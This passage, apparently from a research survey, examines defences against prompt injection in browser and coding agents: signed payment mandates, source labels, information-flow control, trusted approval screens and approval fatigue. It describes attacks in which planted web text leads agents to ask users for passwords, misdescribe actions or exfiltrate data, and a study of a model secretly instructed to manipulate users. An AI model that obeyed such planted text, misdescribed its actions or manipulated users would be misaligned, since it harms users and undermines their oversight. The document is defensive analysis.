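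Such lists protect real banks from a misled agent more than they protect users from fake banks, because a new phishing site probably isn't on any list. OpenAI's default of asking before every new site does cover phishing sites, but the user has to recognize the wrong address among many similar, harmless requests.

Google described its safeguards before auto browse was available. In December 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) called indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers with agents and mentioned user reviews as one place it can appear. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Chrome's agent would ask the user before opening sites with banking or medical information, using the password manager, buying something or sending a message.

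Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026. In its launch post, *The new era of browsing*, Google said the feature would either ask for confirmation or have the user complete tasks such as purchases. In practice, the user had to press the buy button, according to 9to5Google (2026). This lets her check the shop's own page before paying instead of relying on the agent's summary, though it helps much less if the attacker owns the shop.

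OpenAI's cloud browser asks for confirmation in the chat before making a payment or another commitment that is hard to reverse. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether the model or ordinary software writes this request, which matters because a misled model could describe the payment falsely. In June 2026, OpenAI also had the agent in its Atlas browser pause on financial sites to make sure the user was watching.

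### What a signed payment mandate records

In all these products, a shop or payment company has to trust that the user agreed to what the agent is buying. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to give them proof. On 28 April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Version 0.2 came out at the same time.

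The proof is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user authorized. Each purchase has two. The checkout mandate is for the shop and contains the order, which the shop has already signed. The payment mandate is for the payment companies and names the payee, the amount and the card or other means of payment. (In earlier material, PayPal uses the older names "cart mandate" and "intent mandate".)

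The payment mandate also contains a hash of the signed order, a short code calculated from the order's contents. If someone changes an item or a price, the code no longer matches, so a thief can't attach the user's approval to a different order.

When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the resulting order.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows their contents to the user.
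3. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
4. The provider of the card checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment token, and the shop checks the checkout mandate against its order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model to run the trusted surface, the screen that shows users what they are signing. This screen may belong to a bank's app, a digital wallet or a browser, or it may be a separate part of the agent's own application. The protection depends on the screen showing exactly what the user signs. In one example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user sees the merchant's name, a total of $150 and a table with one item, an adult Holland Lop rabbit.

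AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. This is a sound starting point for relayed requests, because a misled agent might tell its user that she is about to pay $3 when the order is for $300. A properly built screen would show her the actual amount.

The user can also sign an authorization in advance and be away when the agent makes the purchase. For example, she might authorize it to buy a certain pair of shoes if the price falls below $100. The agent first has to restate what it expects to buy, and the user approves conditions such as the permitted shops, the items and the highest price. Ordinary software later checks the purchase against these conditions. A hostile page that the agent reads after she has signed can influence the agent's choice within the conditions, but can't raise the price limit.

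AP2 doesn't check whether a purchase is worth making. For example, the operators of the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found could sign an accurate order for a $3 licence key. The trusted surface would show the true payee and price, and the user would approve a useless purchase. AP2's documentation acknowledges that prompt injection may lead an agent to choose malicious products, and describes only ways to limit the loss.

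The signed record could even count against her. The designers want it used as evidence in disputes, and it would show that she saw and agreed to the order, but not that her agent had given her a false reason. AP2 lets the payment networks decide who bears the loss.

It is too early to tell how shoppers will treat these screens, because the sample programs use simulated payment companies and the documentation places fully agentic shopping in the near future.

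### If an agent never asked for secrets in conversation

The strongest simple rule would be that an agent never asks for a password, login code or card number in conversation. Banks have long told customers something similar about their PINs. The rule's great advantage is that the user doesn't have to judge the agent's explanation. If Nora's agent asked for her password in the chat, she would know that something had gone wrong, even if she didn't know how long calendar sessions last or that the agent had visited a forum.

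OpenAI has half of this rule, the advice to users. One page tells them never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, a July 2026 help page, likewise tells them to enter credentials "only in the browser, never in the chat". Neither page promises that ChatGPT won't ask for these details. A promise would be more useful, because people tend to make exceptions to advice when an assistant gives them a reason.

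Even a promise never to ask would not stop a misled agent from asking, so the promise protects users only if they remember it. Few HAT-Lab participants confirmed noticing the one-time notice, and a sentence on a help page probably reaches even fewer people. Developers could put the rule beside the box where users type. A browser that stores passwords could also warn users when they enter one in a chat.

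The rule would have prevented Nora's loss, but it doesn't cover relayed requests that need no secret, such as a payment from a saved card or an approval like the one in WebPromptTrap.

The rule also doesn't stop links to false login pages, and it could make them more convincing. If agents always send people to a web page to sign in, a link like the one in ChatGPhish looks like the correct procedure. A link is still safer than a request in the chat, because the user can inspect the address and her password manager can leave the form blank. Neither safeguard would help someone who called the fake support line in HashJack and read out the password over the phone.

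## Showing users where a request came from

A ban on asking for passwords doesn't cover every relayed request, so users still have to judge the rest. A provenance label could help by showing them where each request came from.

### From a page to a label

To label a request with its source, software records where each piece of content that reaches the agent came from, keeps that record as the agent works, and shows it to the user beside the resulting request.

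Recording the source is the easiest step, because ordinary software fetches the content and already has its address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a web agent could label text by web origin, roughly the name of the site. Such a label would often be too coarse. Nora would learn that her request came from a gardening forum, but not that the person who posted it had joined the day before. The unlabelled alert in ChatGPhish would be labelled as coming from GitHub, a site many programmers trust. In HashJack, the attacker's text arrived in a link to a bank's genuine page, so a label that recorded only the site would attribute the text to the bank.

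FIDES, a Microsoft research system, can keep finer records by putting a separate label on each field of the data a tool returns (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). If a forum delivered every comment as its own field, with the author's name, each comment could have its own label, but many web pages don't separate their content this way.

Researchers handle the carrying step with information-flow control, an established computer security method that labels data and calculates a label for anything made from it. In one version that Costa and colleagues describe, a label is the set of people who may have written the data. If x has the label {Nora} and y has the label {commenter}, anything made from both has the label {Nora, commenter}. A simpler version has only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything made from both kinds of data is untrusted.

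In Nora's case, the last step might add a line above the password request, with the names of the forum and the commenter and a link to the comment.

### What a paraphrase does to a label

Software can copy a source label along with a sentence that an agent copies from a page, but it can't reliably tell which page a sentence came from if the agent read five pages and wrote the sentence itself. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that labels can get lost when models paraphrase, combine and rewrite what they read. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions from outside, calls tracking individual values through a language model "an open problem".

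Many systems therefore assume that every input affected the output. In FIDES, the model's output gets the combined label of all its inputs. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, does the same even when an input had no effect on the output. This rule is safe for blocking actions, because no untrusted source can be left out of the record, but it's much less useful to a reader. If Nora's agent had looked at a dozen pages about the seed swap, every sentence it wrote afterwards, true or false, would have the same dozen names beside it.

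The agent could instead name its sources, as search assistants do with links beside their answers. But if the model chooses those links, they are part of the agent's narration, and a misled model might cite the calendar company for a request that came from the forum.

Researchers are trying to narrow the labels. Costa and colleagues describe another team's method, which finds the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates it from those inputs alone. The new answer is about as useful and can have a narrower label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels that estimate how much information an output contains from each source. An estimate that the password request came mostly from the forum would still help Nora, although attackers would have a reason to write text that scores low.

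Even if an agent paraphrases a relayed request, any link, phone number or account number in it has to reach the user unchanged, or the attacker gains nothing. Software could therefore search for it in the pages the agent has read. The system in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses this kind of exact matching to control actions. It lets an agent send or change something only if the recipient, amount or address appears in the user's own request, or if the user confirms it. A similar check on the agent's messages could trace the fake support number in HashJack to the link that contained it. It wouldn't help Nora, whose agent asked for a password without giving her a link or number to trace.

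### Labels for the model, for other software and for the person

A source label can serve the model, software that restricts the model, or the user. Most of the research concerns the first two.

| Label for | Purpose | In products | In research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Give web text less weight than the user's request | Spotlighting in Chrome | Several methods |
| Enforcement software | Block an action that untrusted text could have caused | FIDES, in a toolkit for developers | CaMeL and newer systems |
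| The person | Judge a request by its source | Activity logs and some warnings, but no source label in the designs below | Prototypes |

Spotlighting, which Parker says Google uses in Chrome, marks web text for the model, but its effect depends on how the model handles the mark. When Xu and colleagues tried spotlighting on eight open models, most of them small, 1,229 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, compared with 1,258 without it. Spotlighting may work better on models trained to treat marked text differently.

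CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses labels to restrict what the agent can do. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, records where every value came from and checks this record against a policy before each tool call. For Nora, the program would look up a date and add an event. The forum comment could corrupt the date, but it couldn't add a step, because the first model wrote the program before the agent opened the forum.

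Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL on 15 open models, and only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, the models completed only 24.9% of tasks under CaMeL, compared with 59.4% with no defence, partly because many of them couldn't write programs that ran. Thirteen of the 15 were small models, though, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the gap will shrink as leading models improve at planning and programming.

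FIDES is more flexible. It replaces untrusted text with a placeholder that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the text. The model may read the text if the task requires it, but its context then counts as untrusted and the software blocks consequential actions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace messages.

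These systems might not have helped Nora, because they guard actions, and her agent only sent her a message. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as "inconsequential" and check their policies right before tool calls, though they mention that developers could check replies too. FIDES already calculates a label for the final reply. If Nora's agent had read the comment and then asked for her password, the software would have labeled that message untrusted, and an interface would only have needed to show her the label.

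Tests of these defences have the same gap. In 20 of the 949 attack cases Xu and colleagues used, the attacker only wanted a particular sentence to appear in the agent's answer. They exclude these cases from the attack success rate because they involve no tool call, and they say CapLite doesn't defend against them. In their worked example, agents using CapLite and two other defences repeated the attacker's sentence. The agent using CaMeL did not, because its planning model never read the review that contained the sentence. That is only one case, and a user who asks for a summary of a page must get text from a model that has read the page.

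*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes labels for the channel in which the user reads replies. The labels are meant to keep confidential data from the wrong audience, so they wouldn't stop a forum comment from reaching Nora.

A follow-up to FIDES comes closer to giving the user a label. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can ask its user to endorse a source instead of approving each action. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user vouches for the email once and the agent does all ten. In AgentDojo, this and other changes cut interruptions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

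Endorsement shows the user the source, but it relies heavily on her judgement. Nora might well endorse the forum page because it had the date she wanted, and the stranger's comment would then be trusted along with everything else on the page. Kolluri and colleagues measured interruptions on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would say yes, so their results don't show whether people endorse the right things.

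### What current products show

According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES became available on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for developers. Software uses the FIDES labels to check tool calls, and a developer would still have to design something for the user to see.

Google took part of CaMeL's idea for Chrome. A separate model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not web content, so a page can't mislead it directly. Google Cloud lists the critic as part of auto browse. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task and keeps a log of the agent's steps for the user. Nora could find the visit to the forum in such a log, but she would have to suspect something before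 looking, and then work out for herself that the visit explained the password request.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check for when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned from the user. OpenAI either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This could stop Nora's password from being sent, but it wouldn't tell her who prompted the agent to ask for it. Neither Parker's account of Chrome nor OpenAI's page mentions a label that would.

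In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found a wide gap between research and products. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval very often or to let an AI reviewer decide with little explanation. Even in the research systems that use security labels, users could often label their own requests but not outside data.

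### Four approval screens compared

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, is the closest test of whether tracing a source improves people's decisions. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

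The researchers built an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action to be approved, and says in a sentence or two what the file contains and where it would go. It also links to the recorded steps behind that statement, which come from monitoring software rather than the agent's own account.

The study compared the ledger with three simpler screens. Each of the 80 participants used one of the four screens to make 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests.

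| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original restriction and time-ordered log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger, with the same facts linked together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell from 66 out of 120 to 29, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. Most of the drop came from giving people more information. The third screen added the user's restriction and the log together, so the results don't show how much the log contributed on its own.

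The last step is the most relevant to provenance labels because it changed only how the facts were arranged. Its effect is also the least certain. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which is consistent with no effect. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen when a violation depended on a connection across several steps, which is where linking the evidence ought to help most.

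Refusals of legitimate requests could matter more outside the laboratory, where few requests are harmful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the study's rates hold. Replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would prevent about three unsafe approvals and lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. In the study, approvals of legitimate requests fell from 110 to 103 out of 120, which could be partly due to chance. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

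The ledger also differs from the label Nora needed because it shows how a file was produced, which software can track by watching the agent read and write files. The request she received was a sentence in a chat, where the paraphrase problem is worst.

### Disclosing a tactic instead of a source

In an October 2026 experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested a different kind of disclosure. They had 488 people ask an AI model for advice on a topic such as managing money. The model had secret instructions to push each person towards a harmful belief. For about half of the participants, a notice interrupted the conversation after the model's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants also saw small tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tag showed the exact phrase,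 the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

People without disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 3.3 points for people with disclosures. The effect is large, and chance can't plausibly explain it. The disclosures weakened people's trust in the model's intentions more than they weakened people's plans to act on its advice.

A tactic label marks pressure in a message, whereas a source label shows who is behind it. The request Nora received was polite and put no pressure on her, so it might not have been given a tactic label. But a source label reading "From a comment on a gardening forum" would be alarming beside a request for her calendar password, however nicely the agent asked.

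Tactic labels also require a judgement that software can't yet make well. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the manipulative model's plan, which a real attacker wouldn't share. When they tried an automatic classifier, its agreement with two researchers was barely better than chance, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other. Recording where text came from doesn't require this kind of judgement, at least until a model paraphrases the text.

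The experiment leaves some doubt about why the disclosures worked. The comparison group received no warning, so the notice alone may account for much of the effect. Every participant talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment didn't test whether the same tags would put people off honest advice.

### What browsers and email programs have taught

The case against source labels is that people have had them for years and often ignore them. Email programs show the sender, and browsers show a link's address when the pointer rests on it. *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research showing that emphasizing the site's name in the address bar helps only people with good technical knowledge. Users easily overlook passive signs, including extra details about an email's sender, and adding more information to them doesn't improve detection. Users also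 get into the habit of clicking through warnings that appear often.

They measured this in their own experiment, in which participants played an office worker with 14 emails to handle, three of them phishing. The main study divided 1,573 people in the United States among four conditions, which differed in what happened after a participant clicked a link.

| After the click | Phishing links followed | Legitimate links followed |
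|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| A page showed the address and asked for confirmation | 57.2% | 87.9% |
| The user dragged the parts of the address into place | 61.0% | 89.4% |
| The user had to identify the site | 35.0% | 82.1% |

The confirmation page is most like a simple provenance label. It clearly helped, but people still followed more than half of the phishing links. Having people drag the address into place took effort but worked no better, so requiring users to do something isn't enough by itself.

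In the most successful condition, people had to pick out, highlight or retype the site's name. If someone expected PayPal but the link led elsewhere, the page pointed out the mismatch. Retyping worked especially well against addresses with small changes, such as one misspelt letter. People followed 17.1% of those links, compared with 79.2% with no intervention.

These tasks took around seven to ten seconds, and participants followed fewer legitimate links, though Lain and colleagues say this difference was not statistically significant. In a longer session with 500 other people, the tasks still worked better than the confirmation page, but participants given the tasks followed 48.8% of phishing links. Among 300 people in Japan, the tasks had almost no advantage, with participants following 57.1% of phishing links with the tasks and 60.7% with the confirmation page.

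One small result from the longer session is relevant to agents. The same suspicious address appeared in a phishing email and in a message from a genuine colleague. Both the tasks and the confirmation page made people more likely to report the phishing email, but neither made them question the colleague's message, probably because they judged it by its sender. Users also trust the agent that relays a request, so a small mark naming the forum may not be enough to make them question a request from an agent with a good record.

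### Labels that interrupt and are cheap to check

This record is arguably stronger evidence against quiet labels than against labels in general. The disclosures and link tasks that worked best interrupted people at the moment of decision and gave them something specific to compare with what they expected. HAT-Lab's warnings loosely fit this pattern, since its interrupting alert seemed to help most where people could easily check the agent's output.

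A source label could be easier to check than a web address. Reading an address takes some knowledge of how addresses work, and many participants in the link study highlighted or typed the wrong part even for legitimate sites. Nora needs no technical knowledge to see that a gardening forum has no reason to ask for her calendar password. If the label also showed the original comment, she could compare it with the agent's version in a few seconds.

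Source labels would help less when the source looks legitimate. If a label traced a request for $3 to the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found, the request might look more convincing. The label shows where a request came from, but the user still has to know whether that source is entitled to make it.

Interruptions must also be rare, or people will learn to dismiss them. Lain and colleagues recommend using their tasks occasionally. An agent could limit its alerts to requests for secrets, payments and approvals, but a browser agent reads untrusted pages in almost every job. If the software marked everything the agent wrote after opening a page, legitimate login requests would trigger the alert as often as phishing ones.

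The placeholders in FIDES could reduce this problem. If the planning model never opened the forum text, a later login request would have no untrusted label and need no alert. An alert would then mean that outside text could have shaped the request. Kolluri and colleagues taught their agent to avoid opening such text without good reason, and it needed no interruptions in a set of web tasks that didn't depend on what the pages said. Nora's errand is harder, because the agent has to get the date from the forum. A second model could extract just the date, so the planner wouldn't read the rest of the page.

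The label also has to come from software that the agent can't control. A misled agent that asks for a password can also write "requested by your calendar provider", and a chat window would show both in the same typeface. The label therefore needs to appear in a separate part of the screen where the model can't write, for the same reason that approval screens need trusted rendering.

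## Approval screens built from the real action

An approval prompt protects a user only if it describes the action that will run when she agrees. Weng (2026) explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that public reports have shown that prompts can misdescribe that action. This can happen because many agents write the description themselves.

Suppose Nora's agent asks whether it may add the seed swap to her calendar, but the pending action would share her whole calendar with the forum commenter. With trusted rendering, software outside the agent draws the approval screen from the pending action itself, so Nora would see that she is about to share her calendar, and with whom. She also needs effect binding, which ties each approval to one exact action. Without it, she might approve a harmless calendar entry and have a different action run in its place.

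### What you see is what you sign

Security researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. When someone signs a contract digitally, a program calculates the signature from the bits of the file. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the signer sees only one possible representation of those bits. A faulty or tampered computer could therefore show one contract and sign another. The signature would be valid, and the signer might be liable for terms she never saw.

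"What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is the requirement that what the user is shown match what the user signs. Josang and Alfayyadh argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature's security depends on the computer that produces it as well as on the cryptography. Some banks and makers of cryptocurrency wallets therefore use a trusted display that gets the payment details directly, so the user doesn't have to rely on what the computer's ordinary software shows.

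European payment rules contain a similar idea, called dynamic linking. When a customer has to authenticate an online payment, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the payment provider to tell her the amount and the payee, and to tie the authentication code to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, so a code for paying a plumber €40 can't be used to pay him €400 or to pay anyone else. The provider must also protect the information on her screen from tampering. The signed mandates in AP2 follow the same principle.

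One of the regulation's exemptions lets a provider skip the authentication for an online payment of up to €30, within limits on the total or number of such payments since it was last applied. The licence key that Zscaler found cost $3, so a European victim might never have to confirm the payee.

The payee and amount describe most of what matters about a payment. An agent can also delete files, run programs and change who has access to an account, and those actions are much harder to reduce to two facts on a screen.

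### Consent Integrity

In June 2026, Weng applied the signing principle to coding agents, which run commands on the user's computer. Two things make this harder than signing a contract. The agent that describes the action may be under the attacker's control, and the action itself is a technical command whose effect the user may not recognise. Weng calls the desired property Consent Integrity and gives it four conditions:

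1. Separate software, the mediator, works out the description from the action itself and takes nothing from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as whether the action sends data over the network, reads passwords or permanently deletes something.
3. The user reads the description and answers it through a channel that the agent can't write to, cover up or answer for her.
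4. The approval works only for the action that the user saw.

No software can fully meet the second condition. A command may start a compiled program, for example, and the mediator often can't determine what that program will do. If the mediator reported only that it had found no danger, the user would wrongly conclude that the action had been checked and was safe. Weng therefore wants the mediator to mark such an action as uninspectable, so that the user knows its effect is unchecked and can refuse it or look into it.

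Weng tested a prototype on two public collections of commands. One lists 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary programs, for instance to read protected files. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

| Prototype's response | Known abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let it pass silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |

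The prototype flagged nine out of ten abuses, but in most of those cases it only reported that it couldn't inspect the command. It reported this even more often for ordinary commands, so that notice alone barely helps a user recognize a dangerous command. Specific warnings are more useful because they appeared more than three times as often for abuses as for ordinary commands.

Both headline figures depend on a list of trusted programs that can run without a prompt. All the abuses that passed silently used a program on the list, and most of the ordinary commands marked uninspectable used a program that wasn't on it. Shortening the list lets fewer abuses through but gives the user more prompts to answer. Weng argues that a mediator that sees only the command can choose a point on this trade-off but can't avoid it. Better analysis helps a little, since silent passes fell from 15% to 10% when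 Weng extended the prototype to recognise more kinds of danger.

The 87% figure probably overstates how often a real programmer would see the mark. The collection covers 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, while most people use the same few repeatedly. A user could add those to the list, although each addition is another program an attacker might abuse.

Weng built the analysis, the descriptions and the link between approval and action, but only assumed that every action has to go through the mediator and that the agent can't interfere with the approval screen. If the agent can bypass the mediator, it can act without asking. If it can interfere with the screen, it can change what the user reads or approve its own request. The tests also used a simple stand-in for a misled agent, not a commercial product, so they provide little evidence of how well the whole system would work.

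### A card in the browser's own window

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of such a screen for browser agents. Before the agent submits a form, the browser reads the form's real destination, recipient and amount. It shows them on a card in a part of the window that web pages can't alter, with refusal as the default. If the user's instructions never mentioned the recipient or the amount, the card displays a warning. The browser checks the recipient and amount again as the form goes out and stops the submission if either has changed.

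A web form is easier to describe than a command because the recipient and the amount are usually in labelled fields. This may be why the card, which required about one confirmation per legitimate task, interrupts users so much less than Weng's prototype would.

Across five models, attacks succeeded in 78% of attempts with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. The small drop with an ordinary prompt suggests that it does very little to stop attacks if its description comes from a label the attacker wrote. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80% with no approval step.

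The zero shows only that the browser put the warning on the right actions, because a program played the user and refused every action that the card marked as high risk. A person might overlook the warning or ignore it.

### The Agent Step-Up gateway

Agent Step-Up moves the approval off the agent's computer altogether. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, published the design in October. It works like this:

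1. The agent sends the action it wants to take to a gateway, a program on another computer that controls access to things like email, files and payments.
2. The gateway rewrites the action in a standard form and calculates a hash from it. Its rules then allow the action, forbid it or require approval.
3. If the action needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only a reference number. The user opens a page on her phone with a card that the gateway has drawn from the stored action.
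4. She approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key that her phone can unlock with a fingerprint. The phone signs a message that contains the hash.
5. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored action once.

If the agent sends a different version after she approves, the hash no longer matches and the gateway runs nothing. In the tests, changing an action after approval never worked against the gateway, but always worked when the approval wasn't tied to the action. The researchers also proved this protection mathematically, using a program that checks security protocols. The guarantee that she approved the effect assumes that she decides from the facts on the card and not from the agent's explanation, and a mathematical proof can't establish that people do this.

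The card lists every recipient, account and web address the action involves. The agent's own explanation appears in a closed box, labeled as untrusted and possibly false.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 609 attacks from AgentDojo in which the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something else. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of these attacks succeeded. With the card, 3% succeeded, and all of those used actions that the gateway's rules allowed without asking.

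This approver was a program that compared every detail of the card with the task. The researchers call it better than any person and treat its result as an upper limit on what the card can do. They also simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is visible. With that approver, 54% of attacks succeeded with or without the card. When the researchers kept the card but removed the agent's explanation, the rate fell to 5%.

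It would therefore be safer to leave the explanation off the card. Even that may not be enough, because a real user would probably have read the agent's messages in the chat before picking up her phone. HAT-Lab's participants often believed what a fluent agent told them, so there is little reason to expect that a label saying "untrusted" would change this.

### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Given only the agent's description, the models refused 30% of the attacks. With the card, they refused 98%, and every model improved.

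In one case, the agent truthfully described an email to the user's boss but left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the description and refused it after seeing the card. No approver, however careful, could have caught the omission from the description alone.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Much of the increase came from placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. A model that saw a placeholder in an email reasonably objected to sending it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. But the test included only 11 harmless requests, so neither figure is a reliable guide to everyday use.

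The models relied little on the untrusted explanation, unlike the simulated approver who believes the agent. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. People might behave differently, so this result only supports showing the explanation to a model.

### A second device and repeated requests

The phone added no measurable protection. When the researchers showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature, attacks succeeded equally often in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an option to allow similar actions in future.

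The researchers never tampered with the computer's display, so the phone had nothing to protect against. It would still be useful if an attacker had taken over the whole computer, and the phone's signature lets an outsider verify later that the user's device approved a particular action. If the browser agent has been misled but the computer itself isn't compromised, a trusted window on the same screen may be enough and would be far less trouble.

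Repeated requests remained a serious weakness because an agent that keeps asking needs the user to make only one mistake. Without limits on the number of requests, this attack always succeeded against a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked a detail. With the gateway's limits, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

Developers haven't done much about this. Kodathala and colleagues looked at ten toolkits for building or connecting agents. They could check seven for a limit on the number of approval requests during a run, and none had one. They could test eight for effect binding, which keeps an approved action from changing before it runs, and four lacked it.

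### Approval fatigue

Accurate approval screens help only users who read them. After many prompts, users tend to approve without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

The most detailed evidence from real use concerns coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by switching on a mode in which the agent never asks. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

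Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The two problems reinforce each other, since a user who is shown an unreadable command has little reason to read the next prompt. Trusted rendering could help if it produces descriptions people understand. A screen that shows "uninspectable" most of the time would probably make fatigue worse.

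These reports can't show how common fatigue is, because people post about disasters and rarely about the thousands of prompts they read properly. Turning prompts off is also a different choice from clicking through them without paying attention. Most of the damage was accidental, and prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But people who approve nearly every prompt get little practice at refusing one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

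According to Hyrax, Anthropic also tested people directly, and they caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer caught 89%. These figures deserve some caution because they are second-hand and come from a company that was promoting automated review. If they are roughly right, fatigue has a large effect, but people missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic made automated review the default for most paying individuals and teams on 14 August 2026 (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*).

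Asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the dangerous actions. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway required approval for every action and in 62% when it required none. When it required approval only for amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, but most of those attacks succeeded through actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The researchers had to guess how quickly people tire of prompts, and the ranking of the approaches changed with their guesses.

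Zhong and colleagues try to avoid many prompts by making actions reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes separately until the user reviews them together at the end, and interrupts her only for sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. This approach suits files better than relayed requests, because a user can't take back a password once a stranger has it, and a payment may also be irreversible.

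### Accurate descriptions and real people

None of the three defences has been tested on people. Weng's guarantee doesn't cover user comprehension, and both Irshad and colleagues and Kodathala and colleagues say a study with human users is still needed. Their attack rates assume an approver who follows certain rules, so they can't predict how often a tired person trying to finish a task would notice the wrong recipient.

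Experiments with simpler screens suggest that many people would miss it or not mind. In Yan's experiment, one group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action and saw accurate descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved. They still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for (96 of 238).

Some of these actions were hardly alarming. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the rate to 32%. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. They may have thought the agent was being helpful, and nothing real was at stake. Still, accurate descriptions alone did not keep the agent within its instructions.

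Exact details may still help. In the 80-person study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests when the screen included these details. The improvement was much smaller than for the simulated approver that compared every detail of the gateway's card with the task.

### Requests made in conversation

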